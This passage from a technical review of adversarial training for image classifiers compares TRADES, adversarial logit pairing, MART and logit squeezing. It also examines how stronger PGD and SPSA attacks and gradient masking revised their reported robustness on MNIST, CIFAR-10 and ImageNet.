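Here $R^*_{nat}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier can achieve, $R_\phi$ is the average of φ on clean images, and $R^*_\phi$ is the lowest possible value of $R_\phi$. The function ψ depends on φ. For the hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max(1-a, 0)$, ψ is the identity function, so the first term on the right is the excess loss on clean images.

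The second term accounts for the boundary error. Suppose λ is 1 and a clean image has a score of 2. If the worst perturbation changes the score to −0.5, the product of the two scores is −1 and the hinge loss is 2. If it lowers the score to 1, the product is 2 and the loss is zero. Any perturbation that flips the score's sign adds at least 1 to the loss. The term does not use the image's label.

Zhang and colleagues also show that no bound of this general form can be tighter for every data distribution. When they trained a network to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007.

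The theorem motivates the training method but does not certify the networks it produces, because PGD only approximates the maximum in the second term. The theorem also covers only two classes, and Zhang and colleagues describe their extension to more classes as a heuristic.

### The TRADES objective

For a network with several classes, let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities it assigns to image $x$. TRADES minimises:

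$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The coefficient β equals 1/λ in the bound. Zhang and colleagues write the second term as the cross-entropy between the two predictions, while later papers such as *SORA* use KL divergence. The two differ only by the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Perturbing the image does not change that entropy, so both versions lead to the same attack. During training, however, cross-entropy would also reward the network for making its clean predictions more confident.

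TRADES differs from ALP in its attack as well as in the distance it penalises. ALP looks for perturbations that change the cross-entropy loss, then penalises the distance between logits. TRADES looks for the perturbation that maximises the divergence, then trains the network to reduce that same divergence. Because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, its gradient there is also zero, so TRADES adds a little random noise before the first step. On CIFAR-10 it then takes ten steps of 0.007, limiting the total perturbation to 0.031, or about 8/255.

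ALP also applies cross-entropy to both the clean image and its adversarial copy, while TRADES applies it only to the clean image. Under TRADES, the network learns to classify the copy indirectly, by matching its prediction for the copy to its prediction for the clean image. Since the KL term doesn't use labels, TRADES can also apply it to unlabelled images.

The coefficient β sets how much clean accuracy the network gives up for robustness. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues varied β for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20 steps of PGD.

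| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

The last increase in β lowered clean accuracy about as much as it raised robustness. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart.

The TRADES paper shows the two extremes with an artificial example. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every time the number increases by ε. A classifier that follows every flip makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring interval, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. TRADES favours the first classifier as β approaches zero and the second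 as β grows without limit.

With β set to 6, a larger CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.04% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%. Stronger attacks later reduced the TRADES figure to about 53% and the baseline to 44.0%, so the advantage remained about nine points. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines cases where TRADES-trained models appear more robust than they are.

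### Two penalties on the same pair of images

The clean cat image from earlier has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. If an attack changes them to 2, 3 and 1, the network classifies the attacked copy as a dog. The probabilities for the three classes are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 for the clean image, and about 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090 for the copy.

ALP's penalty is the squared distance between the logits:

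$$(4-2)^2 + (2-3)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 5$$

The penalty in TRADES is the KL divergence between the probabilities:

$$0.844\log\frac{0.844}{0.245} + 0.114\log\frac{0.114}{0.665} + 0.042\log\frac{0.042}{0.090} \approx 0.81$$

Adding 3 to every logit of the adversarial copy makes them 5, 6 and 4. This shift doesn't change the softmax output, so the KL divergence is still 0.81, but the squared distance rises to 1 + 16 + 9 = 26.

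Algebra separates the part of ALP's penalty that responds to such a shift. Let $d_k = z_k - z'_k$ be the difference for class $k$, $\bar d$ the average difference and $K$ the number of classes. Then:

$$\|z - z'\|_2^2 = \sum_k (d_k - \bar d)^2 + K\bar d^{\,2}$$

The first part measures changes in the logits relative to one another and is about 4.7 both before and after the shift. The second part measures the change in their average, which doesn't affect the prediction. This part rises from 0.3 to 21.3, so after the shift most of ALP's penalty comes from a difference that softmax discards. Gradient descent would even lower the copy's cat logit from 5 toward 4, although the network misclassifies the copy as a dog. It would lower the dog logit faster, so the prediction would still improve.

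Kannan and colleagues knew about this property and thought it might help. On MNIST, ALP did better than virtual adversarial training, which uses KL divergence. This held across several settings, even when they swapped the two predictions in the divergence. They suggest that keeping the average logit the same may improve the learning dynamics, or that the KL divergence's gradient may become too small to be useful.

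Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their theory requires a classification-calibrated loss, meaning that minimising it also minimises classification errors, and they point out that ALP's distance between logits lacks this guarantee. But they did not include ALP among the ten earlier defences they compared with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The two papers therefore do not establish which distance is better, particularly since TRADES also changes the attack and the classification loss.

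### How hard each penalty pulls on the clean image

The KL divergence also treats the two images differently during training. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, derive its gradients with respect to the two sets of logits. With $p$ and $p'$ as the clean and adversarial probabilities, they can be written as:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = p_j\Big(d_j - \sum_k p_k d_k\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = p'_j - p_j$$

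For the original pair of cats, the gradient is −0.60 on the adversarial cat logit and 0.36 on the clean one, so gradient descent raises the first and lowers the second. Across all three logits, the pull on the clean image is a little under 60% as strong as the pull on its adversarial copy. Under ALP the two pulls are equally strong, with gradients of 4 and −4 on the cat logits.

The gap widens as the clean prediction becomes more confident. If the clean cat logit is 10 instead of 4, the correct class has a probability of 99.95%. The KL gradient on the clean cat logit drops to 0.004, while the gradient on the adversarial cat logit is −0.75. ALP's gradients grow to 16 and −16. TRADES therefore acts almost like the pivot loss when clean predictions are confident, although it has no stop-gradient.

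Cui and colleagues use these gradients to show that KL divergence is closer to a squared logit distance than it looks. It trains a network in exactly the same way as the sum of two simpler losses:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k\big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2 \; - \; \sum_k p_k \log p'_k$$

The first loss compares the gaps between pairs of logits, and its gradient flows only through the clean image. Adding a constant to every logit leaves these gaps unchanged. The weights $p_j p_k$ come from the clean prediction, and training treats them as constants. The second loss is cross-entropy with the clean probabilities as its target, and its gradient flows only through the adversarial image.

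Cui and colleagues tested whether the uneven gradients matter by letting the squared loss move the adversarial logits as well. They trained on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, using an improved version of TRADES. Clean accuracy rose from 62.54% to 62.69%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.20% to 30.42%. Changing the weights, which determine the classes the penalty emphasises, made a larger difference in this setting. With smoother weights based on the average prediction for each class, clean accuracy rose to 65.76% and robust accuracy to 31.91%.

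Which classes a penalty emphasizes may matter even more when there are many of them. *THAT* (2021) argues that on such datasets, the many unlikely classes together dominate the KL term. When the clean prediction comes first in the KL divergence, each class's term is multiplied by its clean probability, so unlikely classes can dominate only if together they hold a substantial share of that probability. The squared logit distance instead weights all 1,000 ImageNet logits equally, however unlikely the class.

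KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. For the original pair of cats, it is 0.81 with the clean prediction first and 0.94 with the adversarial prediction first. Zhang and colleagues allow either order. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) puts the adversarial prediction first, while *SORA* puts the clean one first, as do Cui and colleagues. Implementations of TRADES can therefore differ in which image's probabilities weight the sum.

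### MART's emphasis on misclassified images

Like the pivot loss, TRADES pulls the adversarial copy toward the clean image even when the network misclassifies that image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, therefore studied misclassified training images separately. They took a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 13% of its training images and retrained it without perturbing those images. Its robustness fell sharply, whereas leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference.

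Their method, MART, weights the KL penalty by how far the network is from classifying the clean image correctly:

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

The clean cat above has a probability of 0.84 for the correct class, so its penalty has a weight of 0.16. If that probability were 0.1, the weight would be 0.9. The first two terms train the model to give the adversarial copy a high probability for the correct class and a low one for the most likely wrong class. They keep the copy's prediction from just matching a wrong clean prediction. The clean image has no classification term, but raising its probability for the correct class reduces the weight on the penalty.

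On a large CIFAR-10 network, MART had 57.39% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training, compared with 53.16% for TRADES, and their clean accuracy was almost the same. MART generates its attacks by maximising cross-entropy. Wang, Zou and colleagues also tried the TRADES attack, which maximises KL divergence, and found no benefit. This suggests that a KL penalty does not need an attack that maximises the same divergence, at least when the loss also trains the network to classify adversarial examples correctly.

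## Does the benefit come from pairing or from smaller logits?

ALP's penalty falls when the adversarial logits move closer to the clean ones, but also when all the logits get smaller. Suppose a two-class network gives a clean image logits of (4, 1) and its adversarial copy (2, 3). The squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8. Halving both vectors gives (2, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), with a squared distance of 2. The penalty has dropped by three-quarters, but the attack still works because the network still puts the clean image in the first class and the copy in the second.

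Multiplying every logit by a factor γ multiplies the squared distance by γ². Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, point out that the penalty's gradient therefore pushes γ toward zero unless the two logit vectors already match. They argue that this shrinkage accounts for a large part of ALP's benefit.

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the KL divergence in TRADES, but scaling the logits does. Halving the logits in the example lowers the divergence from 1.08 to 0.41 and leaves cosine distance unchanged.

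### How cross-entropy limits the shrinkage

The classification loss normally favours larger logits. If the first class is correct, halving the logits raises the clean image's cross-entropy from 0.05 to 0.20. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues prove in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that if a network can assign any logits to each training image, cross-entropy alone has no finite optimum, because a larger gap in favour of the correct class always lowers the loss. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|^2$ makes the optimal logits finite. With two classes and λ = 0.5, they are about 0.52 and −0.52, giving the correct class a probability of only 74%.

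When the network misclassifies the adversarial copy, however, smaller logits also reduce its cross-entropy. Halving the logits lowers the copy's loss from 1.31 to 0.97, so the sum of the clean and adversarial losses falls from 1.36 to 1.18 even without a pairing penalty. If training could change only the scale of the logits, multiplying them by about 0.45 would minimise this sum. Adding ALP's penalty with a weight of 0.5 would reduce the best factor to about 0.1.

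Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, observed that adversarial training shrank the logits of real networks, and that stronger training attacks shrank them more. Adversarial logit pairing therefore adds to the shrinkage that adversarial training already causes.

### Why smaller logits need not mean more robustness

Halving every logit on every image changes no prediction, so by itself it can't make a network more robust. Shafahi and colleagues express this with an estimate of the smallest perturbation that turns the correct class $y$ into another class $k$. If the logits change roughly linearly with the pixels, it is:

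$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it. Scaling the logits changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Smaller logits go with greater robustness only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor than the gap does. Shafahi and colleagues found this pattern when they compared ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST.

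Kanai and colleagues tested whether small logits are enough to make a network robust. They passed the outputs of CIFAR-10 networks through tanh, which keeps them within fixed bounds, and used the results as the logits. The networks were still vulnerable to PGD at 4/255 when the inputs to tanh were large, even though the logits were small.

Logit scale affects measured robustness. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Croce and Hein divided the model's logits by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged, but PGD then found many more adversarial examples.

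A more recent result may have the same cause. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with its logits divided by 100, then removed the division for testing. Without adversarial training, the network scored 94.29% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 but only 37.32% under a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same limit. Vanishing gradients are a more likely explanation than the real robustness that Xuan and colleagues infer, because removing the division makes the logits 100 times larger. The Carlini–Wagner figure probably overstates robustness too, since an ordinary network still scored 19.19% under the same attack.

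ALP makes logits smaller, so vanishing gradients of this kind are unlikely to explain its gains. If anything, they would make a baseline with larger logits look more robust than it is. Still, comparisons between networks with different logit sizes are safer with an attack loss that doesn't depend on scale, such as the ratio of logit differences used in AutoAttack.

### Shrinking embeddings

Shrinkage can lower a penalty on embeddings more easily than a penalty on logits. The final layer computes $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, so a network can halve its embeddings and double the weights $w_k$. The squared distance between embeddings then falls by three-quarters, while the logits and the cross-entropy stay the same. Only other parts of the training, such as a penalty on large weights, discourage this.

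Shrinking the embeddings can change predictions if the weights don't compensate. Suppose the features favour cat over dog by 3 points and the biases favour dog by 1, so cat wins by 2. Shrinking the embedding to a quarter of its length cuts the features' contribution to 0.75, and dog wins by 0.25. Scaling the logits can't change the prediction because it scales the biases too. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the length of the embedding has no effect on the predicted class when the final layer has no bias.

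The pivot loss doesn't always favour shrinkage. If a common factor γ multiplies both embeddings, the derivatives of the two losses at γ = 1 are:

$$\text{bidirectional: } \; 2\|h'-h\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{pivot: } \; 2\,(h'-h)\cdot h'$$

The derivative of the logit pairing loss with respect to a shared scale factor on both embeddings is positive whenever the embeddings differ, so gradient descent shrinks them. The pivot loss's derivative can have either sign. For a clean embedding of (4, 1) and an adversarial one of (2, 3), the derivatives are 16 for logit pairing and 4 for the pivot loss, so the pivot loss shrinks the embeddings a quarter as strongly. For (3, 1) and (1, 2), the pivot derivative is zero. If an attack mainly shortens the embedding, the pivot derivative is negative and gradient descent enlarges both embeddings.

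In Na and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of MNIST embeddings, the pivot loss shrank the embeddings. It also tightened each digit's cluster and reduced how far the embeddings moved under attack.

Shrinking the whole plot would produce all three changes. To show that pairing did more, Na and colleagues would need to show that the spread within each digit fell relative to the distance between digits, but they measured neither. On CIFAR-10 they plotted the average logit of the correct class for 128 test images. The average and its standard deviation were both smaller with the pivot loss, and they conclude that the margin between classes improved. However, a uniform reduction in scale would also lower both numbers.

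### Pairing images at random

The first evidence that logit size mattered came from an ablation in which Kannan and colleagues paired random clean images. This method, clean logit pairing, splits each batch in half and penalises the squared distance between the logits of images at the same position in each half. It uses no adversarial examples in training.

Kannan and colleagues guessed that the apparent gain in robustness came from the penalty making the logits smaller and the network less overconfident. They tested this with a second method, logit squeezing, which directly penalises the size of each image's logits.

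A short derivation shows how similar the two penalties are. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the logits of two images drawn independently from the same data, with mean $\mu$. Independence means that the expected value of $z \cdot z'$ is $\mu \cdot \mu$, so:

$$\mathbb{E}\|z - z'\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|z'\|^2 - 2\,\|\mu\|^2 = 2\left(\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 - \|\mu\|^2\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the logits, summed over the classes. Clean logit pairing therefore penalises twice this variance and does not penalise the mean logit vector $\mu$, whereas squeezing with the squared norm penalises the variance plus $\|\mu\|^2$.

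With three equally common classes, suppose each image has a logit of 4 for its own class and 1 for each of the others. The average squared norm is 18 and the mean vector is (2, 2, 2), whose squared norm is 12. The variance is therefore 6, and the expected pairing penalty is twice that, or 12. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since a third of them have identical logits and the rest have a squared distance of 18. Subtracting 2 from every logit makes the mean zero without changing any probability, and the pairing penalty is then exactly twice the squeezing penalty.

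On MNIST, squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 93.2% for mixed adversarial training. On SVHN, clean pairing reached 39.1%, compared with 44.4%. Under black-box attacks, both methods beat adversarial training, by 0.8 and 0.4 points. They also add almost no computation, since they need no attacks during training. But the white-box figures come from the same short attacks that Kannan and colleagues used on ALP, and *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* later reduced the MNIST accuracy of both methods to 5% or less.

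The apparent robustness also depended on adding Gaussian noise to the training images. In Kannan and colleagues' experiments, the noise alone raised MNIST accuracy under PGD from almost zero to about 25%. Shafahi and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with the same strong squeezing penalty, one with noise and one without. Under 40 steps of PGD, the network trained with noise scored 76.08% and the one trained without it scored 0.00%, although the network without noise had also become much worse at classifying clean digits.

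### Separating the two effects

Kannan and colleagues did not combine squeezing with adversarial training, so their ablation can't show how much of ALP's own gain comes from smaller logits. Summers and Dinneen took up that question, starting from the four ways ALP usually changes the logits. It raises the adversarial copy's logit for the correct class and lowers its logits for the wrong ones, but cross-entropy on the copy already does both. ALP adds the other two changes, which lower the clean image's correct logit and raise its wrong ones. This makes the clean prediction less confident, much as squeezing does.

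They then trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a perturbation limit of 0.03, just under 8/255. ALP reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02, which lowers their standard deviation by about 30%.

To find out whether that reduction mattered, they added squeezing to adversarial training at several strengths. At the best strength, squeezing gave slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under a 10-step PGD attack. It should have given little of that improvement if ALP worked only by aligning the two images' logits. Adding squeezing to ALP lowered robust accuracy at every strength they tried. This suggests that ALP already shrinks the logits as much as is useful, although squeezing might also interfere with training.

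Their next step was to split the penalty itself:

$$\|z - z'\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \|z'\|^2 - 2\, z \cdot z'$$

For logits (4, 1) and (2, 3), the squared distance is 17 + 13 − 22 = 8. The first two terms penalise large logits and only the last compares the two images, but ALP fixes their relative weights. Summers and Dinneen gave the size terms their own weight and replaced the last term with the cross-entropy between the two predictions. Under 10-step PGD, this version did 1.9 points better than ALP and 5.6 points better than plain adversarial training. ALP's gain over plain adversarial training was therefore about 3.7 points, of which squeezing would account for about two if the experiments share a baseline.

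The effects of pairing and logit size aren't completely separated, because cross-entropy between predictions also depends on the scale of the logits. Summers and Dinneen acknowledge that it can mildly squeeze or expand the logits. The new version also has an extra setting to tune, which could explain part of its advantage.

A larger problem is that these comparisons rely on PGD. Summers and Dinneen also tested their networks with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed images. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly. The combined method uses the split penalty, softened labels and blended training images, so its results don't isolate the effect of pairing.

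| Training | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| ALP | 48.5 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| Combined method | 51.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

ALP's advantage falls from 3.2 points under 20-step PGD to 0.7 under SPSA. The SPSA test used 1,000 images, so a 0.7-point difference is seven images, well within sampling error. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP and the combined method probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD don't reveal, but that some of the gain is real. The evidence for a real gain is stronger for the combined method than for ALP.

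Squeezing does little better against attacks of this kind. Kanai and colleagues added it to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and chose the best of five weights for each attack. An 18-layer network's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 56.8% under SPSA and from 54.5% to 55.4% under Square Attack. A larger network gained 0.9 points under SPSA and nothing under Square Attack. So the half of ALP's gain that squeezing reproduces under PGD may be partly an artefact of PGD.

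### How to read ALP results

The comparisons in the ALP paper don't separate the two effects, because the baseline has no penalty on logit size. A better baseline would be adversarial training with logit squeezing at a tuned weight. Summers and Dinneen's estimate of slightly more than half applies to one network on CIFAR-10 and may not hold for the 24-point gain reported on ImageNet. Still, the estimate adds to the evidence from random pairs that ALP's effect doesn't depend only on matching each adversarial image with its original.

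A small distance between clean and adversarial logits is also weak evidence that pairing has worked, because shrinking all the logits shrinks the distance too. Dividing the squared distance by the sum of the two squared norms removes this effect of scale. In the opening example, this ratio is 8/30 before halving the logits and 2/7.5 afterwards, or 0.27 both times.

Pang and colleagues instead fixed the scale during training by giving every embedding and every class's weight vector a length of 1 and removing the biases, which rules out uniform shrinkage. Under 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, ALP scored 57.69% with this change and adversarial training scored 59.36%. Without it, the figures were 52.29% and 53.97%. ALP was behind by 1.7 points in both cases, so pairing showed no benefit. But the ALP networks also trained on clean images while the others trained only on adversarial ones, which could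 account for the deficit.

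## Do the reported robustness gains survive stronger attacks?

Most of the accuracies given so far come from PGD with 10 to 20 steps. Longer and more varied attacks removed almost all the robustness of the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues released. These attacks also reduced ALP's advantage over adversarial training to a few percentage points, and in some settings to nothing. TRADES's advantage has held up better, although some training runs produce a network that looks more robust under PGD than it is. The pivot loss still lacks a comparable test.

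### Signs of gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss uphill. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as what happens when the local gradient doesn't align usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, so an attacker who searches differently can find them.

Suppose an attacker can change an image along only one direction, by up to 16 units either way. On one side, the loss has a small peak near the clean image, falls, then rises again until the model makes a mistake beyond 14 units. An attack that takes small steps from the clean image stops at the small peak, but one that starts beyond 10 units on that side reaches the mistake. With random starting points, one attempt has a 6/32, or about 19%, chance of success, and ten attempts have an 87% chance of at least one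 success. With thousands of pixels, the region of good starting points can be much smaller. If one start in 1,000 leads to a mistake, a single attempt almost always fails, but 10,000 attempts almost always include a success.

For this reason, a common check is to increase the number of steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the original attack had not converged. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs besides the success of black-box attacks:

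- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger perturbation limit barely increases the attack's success.
- An attack with no limit at all fails on some images.

An attacker who can change the image without limit could replace it with one from another class, so if the attack fails, the attack itself must be flawed. Athalye and colleagues warn that such signs of masked gradients may not cover every case. They also object to artificially limiting the attacker's computation, for example to fewer than several thousand iterations. A network that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust if the attack still succeeds.

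Text classifiers can have the same problem. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that those with badly calibrated confidence mask gradients and appear more robust than they are.

### The attack on the released ALP model

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye published *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* four months after the ALP paper. They first took the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released and raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100, which alone lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of standard PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

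With a limit of 16/255 and random target classes, the ALP model classified 0.6% of the attacked images correctly, compared with the 27.9% reported in the original paper. The attack produced its target class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network also scored about 0% at this limit, so pairing had not made the model more robust, although the attack needed more steps on the ALP model.

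To see why the attack took longer, they plotted the loss around individual test images, with one axis following the sign of the gradient and the other a random pattern of increases and decreases. Around some images, the ALP model had a lower and bumpier loss surface than the undefended network. This fits the attack's slow progress, since PGD has to get past local peaks before the loss rises far enough.

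Such plots can't show whether a network is robust, because they cover only two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and one of the two is random. On MNIST, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted the loss of a network trained with ALP and found a local maximum at the clean image, which should hinder a gradient attack. Yet the network withstood their strongest attack on almost nine images in ten.

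Durgule (2026) gives a similar warning in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* about measurements taken while PGD runs. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and followed 20-step attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average rise in loss and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks better, but this measure also has limits, because the ALP model delayed the attack without preventing it.

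### What was wrong with the objective

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the ALP loss itself. Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective trains the network only on the worst perturbation that the attack can find. The version of ALP that Engstrom and colleagues analysed applies cross-entropy to the clean image and uses the adversarial copy only in the pairing penalty:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, D\big(z(x), z(x')\big)$$

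One concern is that adversarial logit pairing (ALP) applies cross-entropy only to clean images, so it no longer minimises the worst-case classification loss. That is correct, but it can't fully explain ALP's failure, because TRADES also applies cross-entropy only to clean images. Unlike TRADES, ALP doesn't choose perturbations that maximise its own penalty, so its training attack may miss large differences between clean and adversarial logits.

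Engstrom and colleagues also objected to using targeted attacks during training. If the target class for a picture of a cat is "lorry", the attack may never find the much smaller change to the image that would make the model classify it as "dog". Kannan and colleagues had cited advice from Athalye and colleagues to use targeted attacks on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice concerns how to test an attack and doesn't extend to training a defence or showing that it is secure.

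### Which model did the attack break?

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result in private correspondence but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a 50-layer ResNet, and their code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, specifies a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. The 27.9% in the original paper came from a different architecture, Inception v3.

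Training also differed. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the attacked model's classification loss used only clean images, so adversarial copies influenced the model only through the pairing penalty. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding ALP to mixed adversarial training. The attack therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it doesn't show what pairing adds to adversarial training. There seems to be no published attack on the unreleased models, so the 27.9% remains unconfirmed.

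### Searching over attack settings

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* tests the combination that Engstrom and colleagues left out. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with and without pairing on three datasets. They attacked the networks with PGD, first searching over its step size and number of steps, then adding random restarts. They counted an image as robust only if the attack failed on every restart.

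On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 on the 0–255 pixel scale and could change each pixel by at most 76.5 in total. Steps of 50 worked better, presumably because they jump over small bumps in the loss. The strongest attack took 200 steps of this larger size from each of 10,000 starting points, which requires up to two million gradient computations per image, 50,000 times as many as the default. On CIFAR-10, where the limit was 16, the default attack took ten steps of 2, and the strongest took 400 steps of 4 from each of 100 starting points.

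The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images per dataset that were classified correctly. The classification loss covers equal numbers of clean and adversarial images in half-adversarial training, and only adversarial images in fully adversarial training. SPSA ran from a single starting point.

| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, SPSA | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, SPSA | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
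|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 44.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 54.1 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| ALP, classification loss on clean images only | 96.0 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.7 |
| Half-adversarial | 95.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Half-adversarial with ALP | 97.2 | 95.1 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 14.9 | 10.5 |
| Fully adversarial | 95.2 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
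| Fully adversarial with ALP | 96.6 | 95.7 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 6.4 |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing provided almost no real robustness. The MNIST network trained with logit squeezing had its accuracy under attack fall from 70.6% to 39.0% when the attack used more and larger steps from a single starting point, and to 5.0% with 10,000 starting points. Most of the robustness that remained after tuning the steps therefore depended on the attack starting from a bad point.

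Mosbach and colleagues illustrate this with the losses that PGD reached from 10,000 starts on the same image. On these ten-class problems, a loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, guarantees a mistake, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and at least one of the other nine must have a higher one. For some images, only a few starts passed that threshold.

On CIFAR-10, half-adversarial training without pairing behaved differently, because the attack's starting point made little difference once its settings were reasonable. The default attack was too short for this network as well, and tuning the steps reduced accuracy from 18.6% to 8.0%, but 100 restarts reduced it only to 7.3%.

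If SPSA does more damage than PGD, the measured robustness may be illusory, but this warning sign is unreliable on its own. SPSA did more damage than default PGD in every row of the table, including those for adversarial training, so its success partly reflects how weak the default was. After tuning, PGD from a single start reduced the MNIST squeezing network's accuracy to 39.0%, compared with 54.1% for SPSA. The warning sign had disappeared, even though almost all of the remaining accuracy was still illusory. SPSA uses no true gradients, but it also climbs the loss surface step by step and can stop at the same local peaks as PGD.

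### How much ALP adds to adversarial training

ALP's results under the strongest attack were mixed. With half-adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST. With fully adversarial training, it lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST. Under weaker attacks, ALP appeared to improve the accuracy of fully adversarial training on MNIST, by 1.4 points under default PGD and 2.8 under SPSA.

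With 1,000 test images, several of these differences are close to sampling error. The gain on CIFAR-10 is about 2.5 standard errors if the two samples are independent, and the gain and the loss on MNIST are about 1.2 and 1.5. These estimates leave out variation between training runs, which would make the differences even less certain.

Adversarial logit pairing without any cross-entropy on adversarial images also matched or slightly exceeded adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack. The failure that Engstrom and colleagues found on ImageNet therefore doesn't extend to every dataset.

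Networks trained with adversarial logit pairing (ALP) also do poorly under strong attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. Those trained with ALP but without adversarial cross-entropy scored at most 1.4% under the strongest attack with random target classes. Kannan and colleagues had released a model pre-trained on the full ImageNet and fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% when Mosbach and colleagues tuned the attack's steps, and to 3.6% when they added 100 restarts.

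Combining pairing with adversarial training did better. The next table shows accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under the strongest attack. This attack took 400 steps of size 4 from each of 100 starting points and targeted either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Classification loss | Attack used in training | Random target, without ALP | Random target, with ALP | Least likely target, without ALP | Least likely target, with ALP |
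|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-adversarial | Untargeted | 17.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 22.2 |
| Half-adversarial | Least likely class | 9.4 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 17.4 |
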